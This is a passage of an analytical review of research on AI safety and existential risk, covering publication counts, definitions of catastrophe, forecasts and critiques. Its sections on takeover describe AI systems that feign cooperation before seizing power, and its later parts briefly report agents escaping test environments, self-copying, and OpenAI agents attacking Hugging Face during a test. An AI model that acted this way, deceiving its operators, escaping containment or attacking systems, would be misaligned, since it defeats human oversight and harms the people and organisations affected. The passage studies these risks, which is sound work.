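These figures are so large because ETO uses a broad definition. It counts research on making sure that AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions, including work on bias, on explaining a system's decisions, and on keeping it reliable when its input is noisy. ETO chose a wide definition because there is no agreed one, and it describes its figures as estimates.

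Other counts come from conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. One count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by its title and abstract. Its definition of safety excludes general reliability, ethics and fairness, so it is much narrower than ETO's.

| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
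|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

These conferences had 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. The largest group, 657 papers, is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine about "control", which means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its operators. The two topics closest to the question of how hard it would be to stop an AI system thus make up less than 2% of the total, although researchers publish a good deal of such work elsewhere.

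*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports similar results from a separate count. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In both counts, the share of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it more than doubled.

Under a wider definition of safety research, the literature is larger but its growth is less dramatic. *Brainrot* (2026) counts about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Their share of all papers there rose only from about 9% to 12%, while the share in the narrower count above rose sixfold over the same three years. Part of the difference may come from relabelling, as work once described as robustness research may now be presented as safety research. Relabelling would add papers to a narrow count but not to a wide one, which would include them under either label.

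### Why the counts are so far apart

Two studies based on Scopus, a commercial catalogue, give much lower figures because they searched for exact phrases. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. *AI Risk Management* (Bernardelli and Giudici, 2025) searched only titles and keywords for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk", and found 129 documents. Even in this small set, the annual number rose from 9 in 2022 to 53 in 2024.

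| Source | What it counts | Period | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardelli and Giudici | "AI risk" or the full phrase, in titles or keywords | 2015 to early 2025 | 129 |
| Azmi and colleagues | "AI safety" or "safe AI", in titles, abstracts or keywords | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 |
| Jehn and colleagues | Mentions of existential or global catastrophic risk, after sorting; about a quarter are on AI | Up to July 2024 | 1,105 |
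| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Safety papers in a narrow sense | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 |
| ETO | AI safety in a broad sense | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 |

ETO's total works out to 7,500 articles a year, roughly 200 times the number of AI papers that Jehn and colleagues found for 2023. The two figures measure different things, so they do not conflict.

The smaller literature, on existential risk, is not simply a part of the larger one, on AI safety. ETO would count a paper on helping self-driving cars recognise pedestrians in fog as safety research, but Jehn and colleagues' data would include it only if it mentioned existential risk. A philosopher's essay on whether AI could end civilisation would probably appear in Jehn and colleagues' data but not in ETO's, which leaves out work on the indirect effects of AI on society and is less likely to count public policy or papers that mainly reframe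 a problem. An experiment on whether models accept being shut down would fit ETO's definition, but Jehn and colleagues would find it only if the paper used one of their two phrases.

Neither figure measures how many researchers expect a catastrophe, which would require asking them. The engineer may never have thought about human extinction, and the philosopher may have written the essay to dismiss the risk. A researcher who is privately very worried but publishes on something else appears in neither count.

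### How much of the growth is growth in AI

AI research as a whole has grown, so the number of safety papers would have risen somewhat even if researchers had become no more interested in safety. ETO's figure of 312% means that annual output in 2023 was about 4.1 times the 2018 level. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. If it grew at a similar rate from 2018 to 2023, general growth would account for a factor of at least two. Most of the remaining factor, which is about two or slightly less, would come from safety's larger share of the field.

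Growth in the total number of papers explains much less of the rise at the conferences. In 2023, 1.5% of accepted papers were about safety. At that share, the 12,249 papers accepted in 2025 would have included about 187 on safety, but there were 744, about four times as many. The contrast would be even greater if measured from 2019, but there were only nine safety papers that year, so a few classifier errors would change the result a lot.

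Judging by the timing, one reason for the increase may be the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year or so, researchers anywhere could study how a widely used model misbehaved. Before that, much safety research had to use toy systems or imagine future ones. This would explain why so much of the new work concerns present-day models, but we can't infer from it whether the researchers see that work as a step towards preventing a catastrophe or as ordinary engineering.

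AI's share of the literature that names existential risk has stayed fairly steady for over a decade, and papers on subjects such as food security have multiplied too. Growth in AI research is therefore a poor explanation for the growth of this literature. Interest in AI probably contributed, but the whole field was expanding, with new institutes, new funding and popular books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

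### Who writes it

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom produce around 60% of the work on existential and global catastrophic risk. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, and few authors live outside the wealthy OECD countries. About 75% of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and the ten most prolific authors are all men. The AI cluster has a similar imbalance, while the pandemics and biotechnology clusters come closest to equal numbers of men and women.

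Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. Many of the other leading authors work or have worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute (closed in 2024), or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. A small group wrote most of the papers in the clusters on foundations and food security. Authorship in the AI cluster is less concentrated, so the cluster's size does not depend on a few very productive people.

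Jehn and several of his co-authors work at ALLFED or CSER, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on these risks, paid for their study. Working in the field gave them the knowledge to sort the documents, but it also means that members of the field decided what counted as part of it. They published their data and code, so others can check those decisions.

Research on AI safety in ETO's broader sense is distributed differently across countries. China is second to the United States, with 6,772 articles between 2019 and 2024, or 12% of the total. Over that period, annual output grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, which started from a much lower level. Carnegie Mellon University published the most, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These figures exclude articles published only in Chinese.

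American authors had contributed to 30% of the articles in ETO's previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, compared with 21% in the new one. The two periods share five of their six years, so a real change of that size is unlikely. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes improvements to the group's data on where authors work, which probably explain most of the difference.

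Researchers who study AI safety rarely publish with those who study the ethics of AI, such as its fairness to different groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations were within one field or the other. The links between the two fields depend on a small number of people. Safety has grown much faster than ethics, and by 2025 the two were about the same size. *Whose Safety?* puts ethics at a steady 5% to 7% of accepted papers between 2020 and 2025.

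The number of people who work on AI safety full time is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has the equivalent of 620 full-time technical researchers, including safety staff at general AI companies such as Google DeepMind. Most of the recent growth in safety papers at the conferences has come from outside this group. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one.

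## What the literature means by a risk to civilisation

Researchers in this field use two main terms, and Jehn and colleagues give the common definitions. A global catastrophic risk is the risk that a significant fraction of all humans will die, or that people across the world will suffer a significant loss of well-being. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of something similarly bad, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting world dictatorship.

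### Four outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki compare catastrophes by their effects on human life, civilisation and people's influence over their own future. This separates four outcomes that popular accounts often treat as one.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Can they keep or rebuild a civilisation? | Can they steer its future? | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
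| Permanent collapse | Yes | No | Only within narrow limits | Yes |
| Survival without control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extinction | No | No | No | Yes |

If a war that AI helped to start killed two billion people, and the survivors rebuilt their cities and industries over the next 150 years, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It would be existential if the survivors could never rebuild, perhaps because they had lost both the knowledge and the easily mined fuels. An engineered virus that killed everyone would also be an existential catastrophe, because it would cause human extinction. Alternatively, people might live long and comfortable lives while AI systems ran the economy and the state, with no vote, strike or law able to change the arrangement. That could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody and didn't look like a catastrophe.

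A claim about these outcomes needs more evidence than a claim that AI could do serious harm. People live on every continent and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Anyone who argues that it could cause permanent collapse has to explain why society could never recover, since a society that has not recovered after 300 years may still do so in the next century.

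Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of any of these outcomes, but they show how to combine the parts of an estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and a 90% chance that humanity would then avoid all three existential outcomes. The existential risk by this route is 10% × 10% = 1%. The total must also include cases with no such catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of control. If those add 2 percentage points, the total is 3%.

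### Takeover

In the best-known account, an AI system, or the people who control it, gains power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. Both begin with AI systems taking over AI research, much as Good imagined, so that a small lead grows. If AI systems doubled in ability every year, a developer three months ahead of its rivals would have systems about 1.2 times as capable as theirs. With a doubling every month, its systems would be eight times as capable. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons, run cyberattacks and perhaps disable an opponent's means of retaliation.

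In the version that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the operators keep control of their superintelligence and use it to defeat everyone else. The operators could switch it off in minutes but wouldn't want to, and outsiders would have to get past the operators' army to do so. A permanent dictatorship of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, even if the AI had no motive of its own to resist being switched off.

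In the extinction doctrine, the operators lose control, either to a system that cooperates until it suddenly takes over or to many systems that gradually replace people. A sudden takeover requires a system that is hard to shut down, contain and eradicate, because people would presumably try all three. This version therefore relies on the five premises more than any other account does.

Both versions assume that the leader's advantage grows faster than rivals can copy or steal it. A shortage of processors, energy or time to run experiments might also slow research. Amadori and colleagues report the counterargument that AI could ease such shortages by designing better chips and speeding up their production. AI could plausibly improve chip design, but new factories and power stations would still take time to build, and rivals could use the delay to catch up.

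### Damage that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" risk, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption could combine. Each harm makes a society less able to cope with the others. Eventually a shock that the society would once have survived, such as a failure of the electricity grid during a political crisis, might cause it to collapse.

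Some evidence suggests that experts take the early stages seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When the question did not assume rapid progress, the median expert expected little change. But countries can recover from authoritarian rule, and a forecast about two of them is weak evidence about whether civilisation would collapse. The hardest part of Kasirzadeh's account to test is the point at which accumulated damage becomes irreversible.

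This can happen even if every system is easy to shut down. The owner of a recommendation program or a surveillance camera can turn it off at any time. It is harder to correct thousands of separate products and to halt a process that firms, governments and users all keep going.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a slow loss of human influence that need not involve any breakdown. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, one of the main reasons for institutions to look after people weakens. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, might be less responsive to its citizens, as some governments that depend on oil revenue are now.

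A ministry might hand its budget forecasts to an AI system because the system forecasts better, then let it set the budget. People might still hold elections and sign laws after these had stopped making a difference. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate without being disempowered. Airline passengers, for example, give up control of the plane but keep their say over aviation law. The loss would be existential only if people could never take their authority back.

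This outcome could occur even if a superintelligence accepted every shutdown request, because the account does not depend on the AI resisting. A country might never make the request if switching off its AI would leave it poorer and weaker than its neighbours. The systems would be hard to stop only in the sense that people could not correct their role or reverse the process around them. The account needs only one of the five premises, response.

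### Misuse and aggravation

AI could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user wants. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that AI will be able to design "very nasty viruses" and carry out devastating cyberattacks, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton was describing what a superintelligence might do on its own, but a person could direct an AI to do the same things.

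If a chatbot helped someone make a virus, the chatbot's owner could shut it down the same day, but the virus would keep spreading without the AI and would be hard to stop. If the model's weights were public, deleting every copy would matter too, since other people could use theirs to make another virus. Misuse therefore doesn't require a superintelligence or a system with goals of its own. To cause extinction, however, the virus would have to reach isolated populations, and every attempt at treatment and quarantine would have to fail.

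Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim, that existing AI can aggravate other dangers. It can worsen tension between nuclear powers, and it can also damage the supply of reliable information that people need to respond to a pandemic or agree on climate policy. They think this could add to existential risk even if nobody ever builds a system as generally capable as a person.

A small effect can matter if the original danger is large. Suppose the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year and AI raised it to 1.2%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war would rise from about 39% to 45%. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI changes the real figure. Most nuclear wars would also not be existential catastrophes. This account requires at most that people fail to correct how they use AI, not that the AI itself be hard to shut down, contain or eradicate.

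### Adding up the hazards

One researcher might count such a war as a nuclear risk and another as an AI risk. Adding the first researcher's estimate of nuclear risk to the second's estimate of AI risk would then count the war twice.

Early work on global catastrophic risk estimated each hazard separately. Jehn and colleagues name Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with ours, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These figures are his own judgements. He also discussed "risk factors", such as war between great powers, that raise several risks at once.

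Critics of this approach prefer a method from the study of natural disasters, which divides risk into four parts:

- *Hazard*: the event that could do the damage.
- *Exposure*: the people and things in its way.
- *Vulnerability*: how easily it would harm them.
- *Response*: what people do about it, which can reduce the damage or add to it.

Suppose hospitals in 40 countries depend on the same AI model, and a faulty update stops it from working. The update is the hazard, and the 40 countries are exposed to it. If half of them have no manual fallback, 20 lose their hospital services, and how long they go without depends on the response. If nine-tenths of the countries had a fallback, the same fault would disable hospitals in only four, even if the model were no more reliable.

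Dividing the risk in this way suits the accumulative and aggravating accounts, in which most of the danger comes from weak institutions and poor responses. It helps less with a decisive takeover, because everyone would be exposed and a superintelligent opponent could look for whichever weakness people had left. A list of separate hazards is also easier to use than this division when choosing between, say, spending money on vaccines and on AI research, as long as nobody treats the list's figures as independent.

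### A risk to the planet

When people call AI a risk to the planet, they may mean one of two different things. The first is that a superintelligence would take over the Earth's matter and energy, which is the extreme case of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about acquiring resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people are made of atoms that an AI could use for something else. An AI with an open-ended goal might cover farmland with power stations and factories, and so destroy most living things even if harming them was not part of its goal.

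For this to happen, the system would need a motive that outweighed all its others, machines that could mine and build without human workers, and the ability to survive all attempts to stop it. No existing system comes close to meeting these conditions, and only theory supports the claim. The objections to the motive premise apply in full here, since a system could have reason to acquire some resources without having reason to acquire all of them.

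The second claim is that AI already uses a lot of electricity, water and minerals. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or around 1.5% of the world total. It expected this to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of the electricity data centres use, because they also store files, stream films and run websites.

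Neither claim is evidence for the other. The electricity figure is equivalent to an average of about 0.047 terawatts. To warm the planet by a little over half a degree through waste heat alone, machines would have to release roughly 25,000 times as much, or 1,200 terawatts. That is about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Data centres affect the climate mainly through the fuel that power stations burn to supply them, and governments can deal with that as they do in other industries. Although customers would object, the machines are also easy to turn off.

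### Where the probabilities come from

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting asteroids and craters, but nobody can do the same for AI because an AI catastrophe has never happened. One alternative is to break a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six claims, each assuming the earlier ones are true. He gave 65% to people becoming able to build the relevant kind of AI, 80% to their having strong incentives to do so, and 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. He then gave 65% to some of those systems seeking power in ways that do great damage, 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity,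 and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. The result is about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The method lets two people see exactly where they disagree, but moderate changes to the estimates have a large effect. For example, raising the third, fourth and fifth to 60%, 80% and 60% brings the result to 14%.

The other common method is to ask people. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The most quoted question is how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median estimate of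 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

AI Impacts followed its 2023 survey with another round in September 2026, which is now the latest large survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the details. The researchers wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% of them (2,052) responded, and the researchers analysed 1,580 of the responses. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

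But the answers date from December 2024, before most of the shutdown experiments and all of the break-ins of 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. That poll is too small to replace the larger survey, and it asked a different question.

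The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few change their minds. In the pooled answers, barely more than half of respondents gave 10% or higher, so a slightly less worried group would have had a lower median. The mean rose by about two percentage points, which suggests a much smaller change of opinion.

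Low response rates are a more serious problem, because worried researchers may be more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, which nobody knows, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 34% instead of 51%. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample. In an extreme case of selection, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

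The wording of a question also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, a version that asked about people's inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10%, double that of the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment. In the newer survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question. That question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so two people who both answer 10% may have different futures in mind.

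Estimates from well-known individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton thought 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they don't share a period or a set of conditions.

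Asking AI models does not provide an independent check either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 models from 33 developers gave to the AI Impacts question. The models' answers clustered around 10%, while human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models probably learned the figure from published polls.

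The surveys are good evidence that many people who know the technology well do not regard the risk as negligible, but they don't reliably measure its size, because AI experts have no record of successful predictions about the end of civilisation. In the newer AI Impacts survey, more respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher who names a different main concern may still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10%, if other problems seem more pressing or more likely.

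## The main objections to treating AI as a risk to civilisation

Some critics accept that AI can do serious harm but object to describing it as a risk to civilisation. They argue that the description rests on speculation, distracts people from present harms, reflects the values of a narrow group, serves the companies that build AI, and obscures who is responsible for what machines do. Only the first objection is directly about whether the risk is real, while the others are mostly about who talks about the risk and what effect the talk has.

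### How fast machine intelligence could grow

Good expected a machine that could design better machines to set off an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect one. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was a hundred or a thousand times greater than a person's.

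In Bostrom's version of the argument, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimisation power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the amount of design work, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that work each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose an AI does all the design work on itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the work it can do, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. How fast its intelligence grows after that depends on recalcitrance.

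| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | The next doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |
| Stays the same | As long as the last | 10 years |
| Doubles | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |

Bostrom's model assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, halves each time the system's intelligence doubles. Intelligence would then, in theory, become infinite after two years. Bostrom defends the assumption with Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because by 2014 the same rate of progress took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

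Better hardware also adds less intelligence than one might expect. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought linear improvement at best.

Thorstad adds that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit how fast a whole process goes. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

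The best reply is that AI could increase the supply of researchers as well as their ability. Suppose each doubling of ability also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will be finished in three-quarters of the time, and growth will speed up even though ideas are getting harder to find. Growth will slow down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last. Thorstad's evidence from drugs and chips shows that the work increases, but not whether it increases that much in AI research.

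*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical analysis, supports Thorstad on the most extreme case. Growth towards infinity is possible only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero, and it is hard to see how training and testing a new system could take no time. But growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity. In the fastest case in the table, a thousandfold increase would take less than two and a half years even if each doubling took at least a month.

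AI progress in 2026 does not settle the dispute. In Palisade's self-copying test, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. That is a fast rise, but it is on only one task, and a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it is weak evidence of whether intelligence is growing at an accelerating rate.

David Thorstad complained in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, that some defenders of the singularity hypothesis now argue for a "weak" version with no acceleration and no vastly superhuman machine. He thinks this is a different claim that needs its own argument. He is right, but the weaker claim may be enough to cause concern. The argument that a superintelligence could be extremely difficult to stop does not depend on how quickly it arrives. Slower growth would mainly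 give people more time and more experience with weaker systems, which would help them recognise the danger and respond to it.

Thorstad's paper explains what an argument for existential risk would need without an intelligence explosion. The argument would have to show that one system could overpower its rivals even though everyone had time to react, and that a system without near-magical abilities could still destroy civilisation. It would also have to explain why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. The break-ins of 2026 support acting now, since the systems to study and defend against already exist, but they do little to show that such systems could destroy civilisation.

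### Slow adoption and continued human control

The best-known alternative to the catastrophic view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

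Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades, because somebody has to turn a new method into a useful product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. A hospital might get access to an excellent diagnostic model in a day, but take years to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

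AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, and that people can control AI adequately without also giving it the right goals. On adoption, the two sides are partly discussing different harms. Slow adoption limits harm that requires many people to use a system, such as mass unemployment, but not harm that a system causes before it reaches the market. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of a model that no customer had yet adopted.

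Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They note that many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety, and explain that the two rest on different grounds. Their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption. Their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning defences spread across society, which they prefer to relying on a single point of control by restricting who can obtain powerful models. A bank that repairs a flaw in its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses, whereas a restriction on one model fails when somebody leaks the weights. Resilience should also help against a rogue system, though less if the system can find new flaws faster than people repair them.

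Narayanan (2026) later qualified the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, calling it correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but says he isn't losing sleep over it. In an interview for Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he also described existential threats as a valid worry, while maintaining that AI's effects will take decades.

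Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced in November a research organisation that will measure progress towards AI self-improvement, among other things. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

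This brings them closer to their opponents than the label "normal" suggests, since both sides now treat the automation of AI research as something to watch for. The rejected papers are good evidence that the agents could not yet do such work, but they came from only two case studies and are a poor guide to how long that will last. The events of 2026 do not refute a forecast about decades of economic change, but the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs looks weaker after a year in which leading developers repeatedly failed to keep their agents inside a test.

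### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its critics included Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They replied that the letter's hypothetical dangers distracted from existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. An editorial in *Nature* that June also called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

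One objection is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm that AI does today. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as a claim that the distraction results from four effects: such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet.

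Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this chain of causes. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and that executives would dominate policy debates anyway because they are rich and powerful. They cite Governor Newsom, who in 2024 signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, as evidence that politicians were still dealing with present problems.

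Later events have weakened that last example. By the end of 2026 Newsom had ordered a study of kill switches, and members of Congress had proposed several bills about losing control of AI. Politicians now spend time on the risks that critics call a distraction, although this does not prove that they neglect other risks. The paper is also not a neutral source, because one of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

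The best experimental evidence comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who published three survey experiments in 2025 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than existential ones.

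This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which fear of the future crowds out people's other fears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and institutional agendas. People can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but a foundation has limited money and a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also quite different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

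Thorstad told the programme Into AI Safety that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with each dollar, have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more from proven ways of saving lives to work on AI. The programme's host estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $136 million to AI safety in 2024, and just over twice as much to global health. Thorstad puts the cost of saving a life at $5,000, so $136 million could have saved about 27,000 people. If that money would otherwise have gone to global health, the AI grants would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about one in 300,000 to save as many lives on average. Their actual effect could be larger or smaller, and nobody knows how to measure it.

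But this trade-off is between AI safety and malaria nets, while Gebru and Bender are concerned about other harms from AI. Research on those harms has not shrunk. The share of conference papers on AI ethics held steady between 2020 and 2025 while the share on safety rose. Thorstad raises the subtler problem that the term "AI safety" has come to mean preventing extinction, so money given for safety may not reach work on dangers such as military AI.

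Defenders also reply that concerns about present harms and existential risk overlap. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, would help with both. But removing bias from training data, an example Swoboda and colleagues give, might do nothing to prevent a takeover, even though it matters a great deal for present harms.

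The objection that AI risk is a distraction is therefore strongest when it concerns a particular budget, law or research programme, because someone can then name what the money or time would otherwise have gone to. It has little support as a general claim about public attention. Even a proven case of distraction would not show that the risk was small.

### The values of a narrow group

Insiders as well as outsiders have objected that the field reflects a narrow group's values. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism with a moral theory that adds up everyone's well-being, and with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Cremer and Kemp consider the study of global catastrophes vital,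 but argue that a small and powerful minority with unusual beliefs should not decide for all of humanity what counts as a catastrophe or which measures are justified to prevent one.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and Torres, argues that seven overlapping movements motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system with broad human-level abilities. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the 20th century. They say that the systems produced by this race harm marginalised groups, while their builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

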